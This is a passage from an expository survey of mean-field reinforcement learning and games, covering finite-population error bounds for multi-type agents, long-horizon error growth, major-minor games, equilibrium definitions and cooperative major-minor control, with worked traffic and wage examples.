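μ_{t+1}(s′, k) = Σ_{s,a} μ_t(s, k) π_k(a | s, μ_t) P_k(s′ | s, a, μ_t, ν_t).

When each type is treated as infinitely large, one representative agent per type is enough to compute the rewards. With a thousand agents of ten types in a corridor of three cells, the finite model tracks a thousand positions, while the limit tracks ten representatives and 30 shares, which give the fraction of each type in each cell.

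Mondal and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's value in the finite system and its value in the limit. If this gap is at most ε for every policy under consideration, the policy that is best in the limit is within 2ε of the best policy for the finite system. This is because moving from the limit to the finite system can lower its value by up to ε and raise a competitor's by up to ε.

### What the agents respond to

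The error from treating each type as infinitely large depends on what the agents respond to. In the example of cars and lorries on two roads, a driver's travel time may depend on the joint distribution of types and states, such as the share of all vehicles that are lorries on road A. Lorries then have little effect on travel times if they are rare. With this kind of dependence, the error is of order (1/N) Σ √N_k, where N is the total number of agents and N_k is the number of type k.

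Alternatively, agents may respond to the distribution within each type. For example, drivers respond to the share of traffic lights that are green, even if there are only ten lights and 990 cars. With this kind of response, the error is of order Σ 1/√N_k.

Both formulas hold because the distribution within type k is an average over N_k agents, so it fluctuates by about 1/√N_k. If each type is weighted by its share of the agents, N_k/N, this fluctuation contributes √N_k/N to the error. If every type has full weight, it contributes 1/√N_k.

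Finally, agents may respond only to the overall distribution, such as the share of vehicles of any type on road A. Cars and lorries can still have different rewards and move differently. The error is then a mixture, A × (1/N) Σ √N_k + B/√N, where A and B are constants. (The paper's abstract has B/N, but the theorem has B/√N.)

Here are the first two rates for 1,000 agents, leaving out all constants:

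| Sizes of the types | Response to the joint distribution: (1/N) Σ √N_k | Response to each type's distribution: Σ 1/√N_k |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Ten types of 100 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 990 and 10 | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| 999 and 1 | 0.033 | 1.03 |

The mixed rate lies between 0.032 and the value in the middle column. For a given number of types, equal sizes are the worst case for the middle column and the best case for the right-hand column. This is because a tiny type barely affects the error when types are weighted by size, but the smallest type dominates it when each type counts fully.

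In the last row, the type with a single member contributes 1 to the error in the right-hand column, and adding agents of other types does not reduce it. The bridge operator from the first section is the only member of its type and is effectively a major agent. Suppose each driver picks road A with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, where p is the share of operators who have opened their bridge. With one operator, p is either 0 or 1. A model with infinitely many operators, each opening with probability 0.5, has p = 0.5 every morning. It therefore underestimates the average trip by as much as the model that used the average share of 0.5.

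Choosing the more favourable formula doesn't avoid the larger error. An appendix to the paper shows that a response to each type's distribution is also a response to the joint distribution, but with larger Lipschitz constants, which limit how strongly agents can react. The constants grow by a factor of up to N/N_k for the smallest type, which is 100 for ten traffic lights among 1,000 agents and 1,000 for the operator. The rate of 0.033 is then multiplied by a constant that grows with the population.

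Cont and Hu replace the choice between the two formulas with a weight for each type. For games that last a fixed number of steps, the finite-size part of their bound on average exploitability is proportional to

Σ (w_k + N_k/N) × α(N_k),

where w_k measures how strongly rewards and transitions react to type k. With finitely many states and actions, α(N_k) is of order 1/√N_k. Weights proportional to N_k/N give the middle column of the table, and equal weights that don't shrink with N give the right-hand one. Most systems lie somewhere in between. Ten traffic lights among 1,000 agents add about 0.16 with a weight of 0.5, but only about 0.006 with a weight of 0.01.

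Cont and Hu also allow continuous states and actions, for which α can shrink much more slowly. In three dimensions it shrinks like the cube root of 1/N_k, so a single type of 1,000 agents gives an α of 0.1 instead of 0.032. A separate term in the bound accounts for differences between agents of the same type, and it doesn't shrink as N grows. This term uses the root-mean-square difference between the agents' rewards and their type's common model, but for transitions it uses the largest difference of any single agent, so one unusual agent can make the bound loose.

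### How errors build up

If a few too many drivers take road A by chance, the others respond, and the real system drifts away from the infinite-population limit. Mondal and colleagues bound this drift by following the finite system up to time t and the limit afterwards.

Let D_t be the expected distance between the real distribution and the limit's distribution at time t. Take the real distribution at time t and move it forward one step with the limit's formula. The result differs from the real distribution at time t + 1 only because of chance in a single step. Given the current states, agents choose their actions independently, so this difference is at most some small number b, proportional to the rates above. The result also differs from the limit's distribution at time t + 1, because the two started from different distributions. One step of the formula can stretch that starting distance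 by a factor of at most S_P. Therefore

D_{t+1} ≤ b + S_P × D_t.

The two systems start out equal, so D_1 is at most b, D_2 at most b(1 + S_P), and so on. Adding up the resulting reward errors with discount factor γ gives a bound that simplifies to

error ≤ e/(1 − γ) × [C_R √|A| + γ C_P S_R (√|S| + √|A|) / (1 − γS_P)],

where e is the rate (1/N) Σ √N_k, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. C_R and S_R depend on how large and how steep the rewards are, and C_P is 2 plus the Lipschitz constant of the transitions.

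The constants in the bound can be very large. Suppose that each agent in the three-cell corridor receives a reward of 1 minus the share of agents in its own cell. Steps succeed with probability 0.8 whatever the other agents do, policies ignore the crowd, and γ is 0.9. The bound is then about 1,150/√N, or 36 for 1,000 agents. Values in this problem always lie between 0 and 10, so the bound is informative only above about 13,000 agents, and it falls to 1 only at 1.3 million.

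For 1,000 agents, the true error over the whole discounted future is less than 0.007. The average reward is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, and chance raises the expected sum of squares by at most 0.67/N. The bound is much larger because it has to hold for every reward function with the same Lipschitz constants, including functions with a kink. For example, if half the drivers should take road A and everyone loses the distance between the actual share and 0.5, the loss is zero in the limit. When N drivers choose by flipping coins, they lose about 0.4/√N on average, or 0.013 for 1,000 drivers. The 1/√N rate is therefore right for the worst case, but the constants are far too pessimistic.

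### How strongly agents may react

The formula only works if γS_P is less than 1. Otherwise the errors grow faster than discounting shrinks them, and their sum is infinite. When agents respond to the joint distribution, the factor is

S_P = 1 + L_Q + L_P(2 + L_Q),

where L_P is the Lipschitz constant of the transitions and L_Q that of the policies. Even if policies ignore the mean field, so that L_Q is 0, a discount factor of 0.95 requires 1 + 2L_P < 1/0.95, so L_P must be below about 0.026. The limit is 0.056 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. It doesn't depend on N, so adding agents doesn't help.

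With an L_P of 0.026, the probability that a given agent reaches a given cell could change by only about 5 percentage points, even if every agent in the population changed its state and its action. A traffic jam affects drivers far more than that. Even if L_P is 0, the Lipschitz constant for policies, L_Q, has to stay below 0.053, so drivers could hardly react to a jam by choosing another road. Mondal and colleagues justify the Lipschitz condition on policies by pointing out that neural networks usually have bounded weights, but bounded weights don't make the constant small.

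When agents respond to each type's distribution, K multiplies both constants. With ten types and policies that ignore the mean field, L_P must be below about 0.0026. For ten types of equal size this is no stricter in practice, because the distance between two sets of distributions is now a sum over ten types, so the whole population can still shift an agent's probabilities by 5 percentage points. The condition is stricter when sizes differ, because a type with one member then counts as much as a type with 999.

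The condition also limits the benefit of responding only to the overall distribution. In the part of the bound that comes from drift, (1/N) Σ √N_k has a weight of at least γ, and 1/√N has the remaining weight. With γ = 0.95 and ten types of equal size, this part falls from 0.10 to 0.097 at best.

S_P is often too pessimistic because it is never below 1, as if the effect of a difference in state never faded. If a difference in the current state leads to one only half as large in the next state, the 1 becomes 0.5, and at γ = 0.95 the limit on L_P rises from 0.026 to about 0.28. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) uses a finer constant of this kind.

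### Long horizons

Yardim and colleagues show that the build-up of errors can be real and not just a weakness of the proof. They study games with a single type, in which every agent follows the mean-field equilibrium policy. For a game that lasts H steps, they bound exploitability by a quantity of order

H² (1 − L^H) / ((1 − L) √N),

where L plays the same role as S_P. If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the horizon. At L = 1 it becomes H³/√N. This covers games in which the crowd affects rewards but not movements, such as the one that Perolat and colleagues solve with online mirror descent. Exponential growth is then impossible, but doubling the horizon still takes 64 times as many agents to offset.

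A game with six states and two actions proves that exponential growth can happen. Agents start on the left or the right. Each round takes two steps, and a small majority on one side draws a larger majority to that side in the next round. With infinitely many agents, the split starts and stays at exactly half and half, and the only equilibrium policy picks both actions with equal probability. With finitely many agents, the initial split is off by about 1/√N, and this imbalance grows about fivefold per round. All the agents end up on the same side after an expected number of steps of order log N, and having a hundred times as many agents delays this by only about 1.4 rounds.

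The game penalizes agents who keep following the mean-field policy after the collapse, so exploitability grows in proportion to H unless N is at least of order 2^H. The mean-field policy does badly because the population doesn't stay balanced, but the finite game can still be played well. Yardim and colleagues remark that another policy, which is the same at every step, has an exploitability per step of order log N / H, which falls as the game gets longer.

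They find a similar pattern in games that go on forever with a discount factor γ. If one step never increases the distance between two distributions, exploitability is at most of order (1 − γ)⁻³/√N. Without this condition, in some games it is at least of order N^(−log₂(1/γ)). At γ = 0.95 the exponent is only −0.074, so halving exploitability can take nearly 12,000 times as many agents.

The same condition also makes the limit easier to solve. Without it, even finding a distribution that stays the same under a fixed policy is PPAD-complete. Computer scientists believe that PPAD-complete problems, which include finding Nash equilibria in ordinary games, have no fast algorithm.

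For cooperative problems with one type of agent and common noise, *Quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field Markov decision process* (Motte and Pham, 2022) gives a bound that doesn't need γS_P to be below 1. The gap between the finite system and the limit grows over time, but the bounded state space limits its size, and discounting makes the late rewards negligible. This idea already appears in *Mean-field Markov decision processes with common noise and open-loop controls* (2019).

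Suppose the distance between the finite system and its limit starts at 1/√N, doubles every step, and can't exceed 1. With 1,000 agents, it starts at 0.032 and reaches 1 after five steps. The limit's predictions are worthless from then on, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, rewards five steps away count for only 0.95^5 = 0.77 of their value. The overall error is therefore about 0.77, which is finite but too large to be useful. With γ = 0.5, the same calculation gives 0.03, which matches the usual 1/√N rate.

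Motte and Pham's general result has the same form. The error is at most of order M^η, where M is the typical distance between a sample of N agents and the distribution it comes from. M is at best of order 1/√N. The exponent η is the smaller of 1 and |ln γ| / ln(2K_F), where K_F is a Lipschitz constant for the transitions. If 2K_F is at most 1/γ, η is 1 and the error is at most of order M. With K_F = 1 and γ = 0.95, η is 0.074.

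Their comparison is also more demanding than that of Mondal and colleagues because it includes policies under which every agent behaves differently and reacts to the random events that affect the others. A good mean-field policy is near-optimal even compared with these policies.

Mekkaoui and Pham (2026), in *Non-Exchangeable Mean Field Markov Decision Processes with common noise*, extend the result to agents who differ. Each agent has a label between 0 and 1, and rewards and transitions depend on the label. A type is then a range of labels whose agents behave alike, but behaviour can also change gradually from one agent to the next. The exponent has the same meaning as before, and two extra terms measure how far the rewards and transitions of the N-agent system are from those of the limit. However, the label adds a dimension to the comparison between a sample and its distribution, and in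 three or more dimensions M shrinks more slowly than 1/√N.

In some systems, the approximation error doesn't accumulate over a long horizon. *Uniform-in-time convergence and turnpike properties of linear-quadratic mean field control problems* (2026) proves that convergence to the limit is uniform in time for cooperative agents with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, assuming that a suitable control can keep the system stable.

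### Learning the policies

The bounds apply to any given policy, but they don't provide a way to find a good one. To do that, Mondal and colleagues treat the K representatives as a single agent whose state is their K states plus the distribution μ, and whose action is their K actions. Given their states and μ, the representatives choose independently, so the number of action combinations doesn't make learning exponentially harder as K grows.

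They train the policies with natural policy gradient. An ordinary policy gradient method adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that increases reward fastest for a given change in the parameters. The natural version measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Simulate the limit and stop with probability 1 − γ after each step. The point where the simulation stops is a sample, and late points are rarer in the same way that discounting makes them less important.
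2. Estimate the advantage of the sampled actions, which is how much better they are than the policy's average choice in that situation.
3. After many such samples, fit a direction w that predicts the advantages from the gradients of the log-probabilities of the actions.
4. Move the parameters a small step along w.

Under several regularity assumptions, about ε⁻³ samples are enough to bring the average value of the policies produced during training within ε of the optimum in the limit. A further error of √ε_bias/(1 − γ) remains if the network can't represent a good enough policy, where ε_bias measures how poorly the network fits the advantages. At γ = 0.95, this error is 20√ε_bias.

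Training beyond the accuracy of the mean-field approximation makes little sense, so Mondal and colleagues set the training error ε to the approximation error. Ignoring constants, this takes about 32,000 samples for 1,000 agents of a single type and 1,000 samples for ten types of 100 agents each. The second problem needs fewer samples only because its approximation is less accurate. The work per sample is proportional to the number of types K instead of the number of agents N, so it is about 100 times smaller for 1,000 agents of ten types.

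These savings require a known model, because the sampler computes each new distribution from the transition probabilities. An algorithm that learns from real agents has to estimate the distribution. Carmona and Laurière list histograms and random subsets of agents among the usual methods, both of which add further error.

The published formulas and pseudocode also need some repairs. The formula for the Q-function adds up the K representatives' rewards with equal weights, so ten vans would count as much as 990 cars, although the sampler correctly weights the types by size. The sampler has a more serious problem in step 2. It runs a simulation from the sampled actions, adds up the rewards, and only then flips a coin to decide whether the total counts as the value of those actions or as the policy's average value. The two cases have the same distribution, so the estimated advantage is zero on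 average for every action, and training would not steer the policy toward better actions. The coin flip has to come first, and in the second case the sampler has to draw new actions from the policy. The sampler also leaves out the reward for the first step of the simulation. These mistakes in the pseudocode don't affect the error bounds, but Mondal and colleagues report no experiments that would have exposed them.

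## What changes when one agent stays influential in a large population?

The error bounds for types break down when a type has only one member, so major-minor models treat the bridge operator as an individual and use a mean field only for the drivers.

### The model

Cui, Dayanıklı and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Discrete-Time Major-Minor Mean Field Games*, define such a game with one major agent, N minor agents, and finitely many states and actions. Let s⁰ and a⁰ be the major agent's state and action, and s and a those of a minor agent. In each step, all agents draw their actions at the same time from their policies:

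a ~ π(s, s⁰, μ) and a⁰ ~ π⁰(s⁰, μ).

Then the states change:

s′ ~ P(s, a, s⁰, a⁰, μ) and s⁰′ ~ P⁰(s⁰, a⁰, μ).

A minor agent's next state depends on its own state s and action a, the major agent's state s⁰ and action a⁰, and the mean field μ. The major agent's next state depends only on s⁰, a⁰ and μ, so no individual minor agent affects it. Each agent's reward depends on the same inputs as its next state, so the reward is r(s, a, s⁰, a⁰, μ) for a minor agent and r⁰(s⁰, a⁰, μ) for the major agent. In the bridge example, s⁰ is the position of the bridge, a⁰ is the decision to move it or leave it, and μ is the share of drivers on each road.

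Cui and colleagues note that the model extends to several major agents and several types of minor agents. It can therefore describe a road network in which cars and lorries are two types of minor agent and a bridge operator is a major agent.

### Why the mean field becomes random

With infinitely many minor agents, the mean field changes according to

μ′(s′) = Σ_{s,a} μ(s) π(a | s, s⁰, μ) P(s′ | s, a, s⁰, a⁰, μ).

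This formula is deterministic given s⁰, a⁰ and μ. But s⁰ and a⁰ are random, so nobody can compute the path of μ in advance.

For example, suppose that a fifth of the drivers reconsider their route each day. They switch to road A if the bridge is open and to road B if it is closed, while everyone else keeps to their old route. The share on A is then 0.8 times the old share, plus 0.2 if the bridge is open. Starting from 0.5, three days can go like this:

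| Bridge | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| open, open, closed | 0.600 | 0.680 | 0.544 |
| open, closed, open | 0.600 | 0.480 | 0.584 |
| closed, open, open | 0.400 | 0.520 | 0.616 |

The bridge is open on two days out of three in every row, but the final shares differ. So a driver predicting tomorrow's traffic needs to know either the current share or the whole sequence of openings and closures.

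Both options have drawbacks. The number of possible sequences grows from eight after three days to about a million after twenty. A sequence determines the share only if the drivers' policy is known. If half the drivers reconsidered each day instead of a fifth, the same sequence would lead to different shares. The share is a single number, but it can take any value between 0 and 1, so a table can't list every case.

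In a mean-field game without a major agent or common noise, the path of μ is the same every time the game is played, so a policy that depends only on an agent's own state and the time is enough, as in online mirror descent.

### What still holds for finite populations

The drivers are still nearly independent given the history of the bridge, so propagation of chaos still holds in a weaker form. The operator's random choices in the real city are separate from those in the model, so a run of one need not resemble a run of the other, although the probabilities of the outcomes are close.

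Cui and colleagues prove this for transitions and policies that satisfy Lipschitz conditions. The expected value of any Lipschitz function of the states, the actions and the mean field at a given step differs between the game with N minor agents and the limit by at most order 1/√N. If the rewards are Lipschitz too, an equilibrium of the limit is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the finite game, with ε of order 1/√N. Neither the major agent nor any minor agent can then gain more than ε by deviating alone. The constant factor can grow with the length of the game, as it does without a major agent.

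### Major agents and common noise

Unlike common noise, a major agent chooses actions, but this makes little difference to a driver. An operator who follows a fixed policy affects drivers in the same way as weather that closes the bridge with the same probabilities, so the drivers' side of the problem is a mean-field game with common noise.

Unlike the weather, the operator has a goal, so its policy must also be a best response to the drivers' policy, just as theirs must be a best response to the operator's. The noise now depends on what the drivers do, for example if the operator opens the bridge whenever road B is full. Cui and colleagues give this dependence as the reason major agents are harder to handle than common noise.

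A game can have both a major agent and common noise. *Lipschitz solutions to mean field games with a major player and applications* (Meynard, 2026) reduces one such game, in which shared random shocks move all minor agents by the same amount, to a game without separate common noise. The reduction adds the accumulated shocks to the major agent's state, as a part that it can't control, and measures every minor agent's position relative to them. In one dimension, the reduction works unless the shared shocks are perfectly correlated with the major agent's own noise.

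### Who can take the crowd as given

When one driver changes policy, the share of drivers on road A moves by at most 1/N, which goes to zero as N grows. In the limit, the operator sees the same traffic and behaves the same way, so the driver can treat both the crowd and the operator as given.

When the operator changes policy, the traffic changes even if no driver changes policy. A policy specifies what to do in each situation, and the operator has put the drivers in different situations. The operator therefore can't treat the crowd's behavior as fixed when choosing a policy.

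The equations for the two value functions show the same asymmetry. In a game with a fixed number of steps, each value on the left is for the current step, and the values on the right are for the next one:

V(s, s⁰, μ) = max_a E[r(s, a, s⁰, a⁰, μ) + V(s′, s⁰′, μ′)]

V⁰(s⁰, μ) = max_{a⁰} E[r⁰(s⁰, a⁰, μ) + V⁰(s⁰′, μ′)]

The next mean field μ′ depends on s⁰ and a⁰ but not on any single minor agent's action, so the maximum in the equation for V is over an action that does not affect μ′. In the equation for V⁰, the major agent's action can change μ′ directly, through the minor agents' transitions. It can also change later mean fields through s⁰′, because the minor agents react to s⁰′.

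At an equilibrium, both equations hold at once. The minor agents' policy π achieves the maximum in the first, the major agent's policy π⁰ achieves it in the second, and μ′ is the distribution that results when all minor agents follow π.

### A city and its small firms

Minyi Huang introduced major agents to mean-field games in 2010, for agents with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Linear dynamics means that the next state is a weighted sum of states and actions plus noise. Quadratic costs grow with the square of the distance from a target. These models are easy to solve because the best action is a linear function of the state and, if the agents respond only to the population's average, the rest of the distribution doesn't matter.

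The following example has these features but lasts only one round. A city government is the largest employer in town, and many small firms employ everyone else. The city plans to raise wages by a⁰ euros an hour. Bargaining with the unions adds a random amount w, which is zero on average, so the actual raise is y = a⁰ + w. Contracts give workers at every small firm a quarter of y. Each firm sees y and adds a raise a of its own, so its workers get a total raise of x = a + y/4. Let m be the average of x over all firms.

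A firm wants to end up halfway between the city's raise and the average firm's raise, but it has to pay for the raises it adds. It minimises

(x − (y + m)/2)² + a².

The city wants the firms' raises to average 1 euro, and its own raise costs money too. It minimises the expected value of

(m − 1)² + (a⁰)²/4.

A single firm can't change m, so it treats both y and m as given. Setting the derivative of its cost to zero gives a = y/8 + m/4. All firms are alike, so m = a + y/4. Together, these equations give a = y/4 and m = y/2. If the city raises wages by 1 euro, each firm adds 25 cents to the automatic 25 cents.

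The best plan for the city depends on what it holds fixed when it considers a different raise:

| What the city holds fixed | Expected rise in m per extra euro | City's planned raise | Average raise in firms | City's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firms' total raises x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The raises a that the firms add | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| The firms' policy a = y/4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

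(The costs leave out a term for the bargaining noise, which is the same in every row.)

If the city takes the firms' total raises as given, its own raise seems to achieve nothing, so it doesn't plan one. If it takes only their added raises as given, it counts the 25 cents that the contracts pass on but misses the 25 cents that firms add in response. If it takes the firms' policy as given, it counts both, so its forecast is correct and its cost is the lowest of the three.

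### Open-loop and closed-loop equilibria

The definitions in the literature differ in much the same way. Nourian and Caines extended Huang's approach to nonlinear dynamics in 2013. According to *Major-minor mean field games* (Delarue and Mou, 2025), Nourian and Caines compute the major agent's response for a fixed state of the population, as the city does when it takes the firms' total raises as given.

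Carmona and Zhu argued in 2016 that the mean field should change when the major agent changes its strategy. They used open-loop strategies, in which an agent's actions depend on the time and the random shocks so far, but not on what other agents have done. If the major agent deviates, the minor agents keep taking the same actions, although the consequences of those actions may change. This corresponds to a city that takes the firms' added raises as given.

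In 2017, Carmona and Wang also defined a closed-loop version, in which actions are functions of the current states. If the major agent deviates, the minor agents' policies stay the same, but their actions change because they see a different state. This corresponds to a city that takes the firms' policy as given. The policies π(s, s⁰, μ) in the model of Cui and colleagues are also closed-loop, like most policies in reinforcement learning.

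The distinction matters most when the major agent affects the minor agents' rewards but not their dynamics, as in the model of Delarue and Mou. Open-loop minor agents would then not react to a deviation by the major agent. Delarue and Mou point out that the kind of strategy makes no difference for deviations by a minor agent, because these change neither the crowd nor the major agent.

Huang's *Mean Field Stochastic Games with Discrete States and Mixed Players* (2012) presents an early model with this structure in discrete time and with discrete states. It studies Markov decision processes in which agents affect one another's costs but not one another's transitions. A major agent can therefore influence the distribution of minor agents only by changing their incentives. A random difference equation describes the limiting distribution, and the resulting strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium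 if the consistency equations for the mean field have a solution. More than a decade later, Cui and colleagues proposed a model in which transitions can depend on the major agent and the mean field, along with a learning algorithm.

All of these are Nash equilibria, in which no agent moves first. If the major agent announces a policy and the minor agents then reach a new equilibrium among themselves, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, which can differ from all of them.

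### Three routes to the same equilibrium

In 2018, Lasry and Lions proposed a third approach, which describes the game by a pair of master equations. A master equation is a differential equation for a value function that has the whole population distribution as an input. The equations for V and V⁰ above are a discrete-time counterpart. One master equation gives a minor agent's value at each time as a function of its own position, the major agent's position and the distribution. The other gives the major agent's value, which doesn't depend on any single minor agent's position.

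*Remarks on Nash equilibria in mean field game models* (Cardaliaguet, Cirant and Porretta, 2018) shows that, for closed-loop strategies, these definitions agree with each other and with the limit of finite-player games as the number of players grows.

The first part starts from a smooth solution of the master equations and derives a policy for each kind of agent from it. Along any path a deviating agent could produce, the change in its value function is bounded by the accumulated running cost, so deviating can't improve on the value that the policy achieves. For the major agent, the calculation accounts for how the distribution of minor agents changes as they react. The two policies form a closed-loop equilibrium in the sense of Carmona and Wang.

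The second part starts from the game with N minor agents, which has N + 1 coupled equations, one for each player. If these equations and the master equations both have smooth solutions, their values differ by at most a constant times 1/N times a factor that grows with the minor agents' average distance from the origin.

This rate is faster than the usual 1/√N for two reasons. First, the comparison evaluates the master equations at the actual positions of the N agents, so it excludes the error from a random starting distribution. Second, the solutions are smooth, so they have none of the kinks that make 1/√N the worst-case rate.

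So the closed-loop definition, the master equations and the limit of finite games give the same equilibria if the smooth solutions exist. The open-loop equilibria still differ, as in the city example.

### Why noise helps

Cardaliaguet and colleagues had proved in a companion paper that such solutions exist over short time horizons. Existence is harder to prove over long horizons because the usual method builds a solution backwards from the end of the game in small steps, and the length of each step depends on how sharply the policies react to the mean field and the major agent. If the reactions become sharper with every step, the steps get shorter and may never reach the start of the game.

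Meynard compares this to the equation dy/dt = y² with y(0) = 1. Its solution, 1/(1 − t), is smooth until it becomes infinite at t = 1.

Randomness in the major agent's own state can help, and the city example shows one reason. Suppose there is no bargaining noise, so the city's raise is exactly what it plans. Then it is also a closed-loop equilibrium for every firm to add 1/6 of a euro whatever the city does, and for the city to plan a raise of 2/3 of a euro. The firms have no reason to change because 1/6 is the best response to a raise of 2/3, and the city has no reason to change because the firms wouldn't react to a different raise. Not reacting would be a mistake, but the firms never make it because the city never chooses a different raise.

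Now suppose w is normally distributed with any positive variance. Every raise is then possible, and a firm that always adds 1/6 does worse than one that adds y/4. This leaves only the equilibrium in which firms follow the policy a = y/4 and the city plans a raise of 1 euro.

### Existence over long horizons

Delarue and Mou prove a general result in continuous time. The major agent's position X⁰ and a minor agent's position X follow

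dX⁰ = α⁰ dt + σ₀ dB⁰ and dX = α dt + dB.

The controls α⁰ and α are the velocities the agents choose. B⁰ and B are independent Brownian motions (continuous-time random walks), and σ₀ is the strength of the major agent's noise. The paper calls B⁰ "common noise" because it affects all the minor agents through the major agent's position.

For any finite horizon T, the main theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium if σ₀ is above some threshold and the minor agents' costs are monotone. Monotonicity is the same aversion to crowds assumed in the convergence proof for online mirror descent, and here it must hold for every position of the major agent. The major agent's own costs need not be monotone. The theorem also assumes that interaction costs are smooth and bounded, and that the minor agents move in a space that wraps around at the edges. The equilibrium is unique among those in which the noise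 determines the path of the game and the minor agents' policies react smoothly enough to the distribution. With some extra smoothness, the master equations also have a unique smooth solution. Delarue and Mou know of no earlier result of this kind for horizons of arbitrary length.

The proof relies on noise making different strategies harder to distinguish. In one dimension, if one major agent drifts at speed 1 and another doesn't drift, the distributions of their positions after one unit of time overlap by about 62% when σ₀ is 1 and by 96% when σ₀ is 10. When the noise is strong, changing the major agent's strategy therefore has little effect on the distribution of its paths, which weakens the feedback between the major agent and the crowd.

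The threshold can depend on the horizon, perhaps because drift grows in proportion to time while the spread of the noise grows only with the square root of time. In the same calculation, the overlap at σ₀ = 10 is back down to 62% after 100 units of time.

Delarue and Mou give a condition under which a single threshold works for every horizon. Each side's running costs must depend less and less on the other side over time, with the dependence fading fast enough that the total influence over the whole game stays below a fixed bound. This allows an influence that halves every year but rules out a constant one, such as that of a bridge that matters as much to drivers in ten years as it does today. Costs at the end of the game may still depend on both sides.

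The theorem therefore gives a weaker guarantee in the cases where a major agent matters most. It covers only a major agent whose movements are noisy enough relative to its incentives, and no general formula gives the required noise level for a given application. It would not cover a bridge operator or a regulator with precise control over its own state.

### Replacing the decoupling condition

Meynard uses a different kind of monotonicity, called displacement monotonicity, to obtain a threshold that doesn't depend on the horizon, without requiring the two sides to decouple. Displacement monotonicity concerns how costs change as agents move, rather than how attractive places are before and after a crowd arrives. When agents shift from one arrangement to another, their marginal costs must increase, on average, in the direction of the shift.

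The firms in the example violate the condition of Delarue and Mou, because each firm wants its raise to be close to the average, but they satisfy displacement monotonicity. A firm's marginal cost rises by 4 for each euro it adds to its own raise and falls by only 1 for each euro the average rises. Marginal costs therefore still rise when all firms increase their raises together, as displacement monotonicity requires.

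Meynard requires a joint version of monotonicity that also covers the major agent. The major agent's own dynamics must pull it back towards a stable position, like a price that returns to its normal level unless someone intervenes. Delarue and Mou don't impose this strong requirement. Given joint monotonicity and enough noise, there is a unique solution over any finite horizon.

The noise threshold is the same for all horizons if one of two further conditions holds. The first is that the major agent discounts the future heavily enough, which Meynard considers less interesting because such an agent gives little weight to the long run. The second limits how strongly the major agent's running costs can depend on its own position and on the crowd when it steers hard.

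Over short horizons, Meynard's result requires only Lipschitz conditions and some noise, however weak, in the major agent's state. The result also extends to games in which agents respond to the distribution of actions as well as positions. Under the monotonicity conditions, a method that repeatedly solves simpler, decoupled equations converges to the solution exponentially fast.

*Local Well-posedness of General Mean Field Game Master Equations* (Mou, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) also treats short horizons. It allows the noise to vanish, but requires the functions that define the game to have continuous second derivatives. The master equations then have a unique smooth solution if the game is short enough. One difficulty is that the minor agents react to the major agent's position, which depends on its strategy. The proof therefore uses an auxiliary game in which they react to the major agent's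 noise instead, and shows that both games have the same master equations.

According to Mou and colleagues, Delarue and Mou's result holds over long horizons under monotonicity. The result also requires the strong noise, so neither 2026 paper removes the noise condition for long games.

### Discrete time

These theorems assume continuous time and continuous positions, so they don't apply directly to the finite models that are common in reinforcement learning. Cui and colleagues leave open whether an equilibrium exists in their own discrete-time game, which they call a difficult question for policies that depend on a random mean field. Existence might be easier to prove for policies that ignore the mean field, but their algorithm uses dynamic programming, which produces policies that depend on the state of the whole system.

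One suggested approach is to compute a candidate policy pair and measure its exploitability separately for the minor agents and the major agent. If neither a minor agent nor the major agent can gain more than ε by changing its own policy, the candidate is an ε-equilibrium of the limiting game, whether or not an exact equilibrium exists. Both measurements are needed because the minor agents may have almost nothing to gain while the major agent could still do much better.

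## How is a cooperative team with a major agent trained?

If the major agent and the minor agents share one goal, a planner can choose all their behaviour at once, as in mean-field control, instead of looking for an equilibrium. For example, a delivery company may run one truck and hundreds of drones that load and unload at the truck. The truck's route affects every drone, and the truck and drones all earn money for the same firm.

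In *Major-Minor Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Cui and colleagues study this problem, which they call major-minor mean-field control. They know of no earlier discrete-time cooperative model that includes a major agent.

### One decision process for the whole team

The agents move as in the major-minor game, but the whole team shares one reward, r(s⁰, a⁰, μ). If agents have individual rewards, r can be their average.

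At the equilibrium of the game between the city and its small firms, the city raises wages by 1 euro and each firm adds 25 cents. The city's cost is 0.50 and the average firm's is 0.125, for a total of 0.625. A planner who minimises this total would have the city raise wages by only 49 cents and each firm add 43 cents, which lowers the total to 0.446. But the average firm's cost rises to 0.187, and any one firm could cut its own cost to 0.08 by adding only 20 cents. The planner's solution therefore needs agents that follow instructions, such as drones with one owner.

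The planner's problem is a Markov decision process with a single decision-maker. The state is the pair (s⁰, μ), where s⁰ is the major agent's state and μ is the distribution of the minor agents over their states. The action consists of the major agent's action a⁰ and a decision rule d, shared by all minor agents, which gives the probability d(a | s) that a minor agent in state s takes action a. On a 5 × 5 grid with five possible moves, the rule is a table of 125 probabilities, whereas 300 agents have about 5 × 10^209 joint moves.

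The best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s⁰, μ) = max over d and a⁰ of { r(s⁰, a⁰, μ) + γ E[V(s⁰′, μ′)] }.

The next mean field μ′ is a deterministic function of s⁰, a⁰, μ and d, given by the same formula as in the game, so the expectation is only over the major agent's next state s⁰′.

Formally, the planner's action contains the joint distribution h(s, a) = μ(s) d(a | s) instead of d. The two are interchangeable, except that h doesn't specify d(a | s) for states with no agents.

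Cui and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists if rewards and transitions satisfy Lipschitz conditions and the sets of states and actions are compact, which covers finite sets and bounded regions that include their edges. This policy is stationary, meaning it doesn't depend on time, and deterministic, meaning it always chooses the same rule and major action in the same situation. The rule can still be random. For example, if all the drones are in one place, the planner can tell each of them to flip a coin between left and right.

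It is much easier to prove that an optimal policy exists here than that an equilibrium exists in the game, which Cui's other paper leaves open. An equilibrium requires two policies that are best responses to each other, and each side's best response can jump when the other side's policy changes slightly. The planner only has to pick the best available action, and a continuous function on a compact set always has a maximum.

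### From the limit to a finite team

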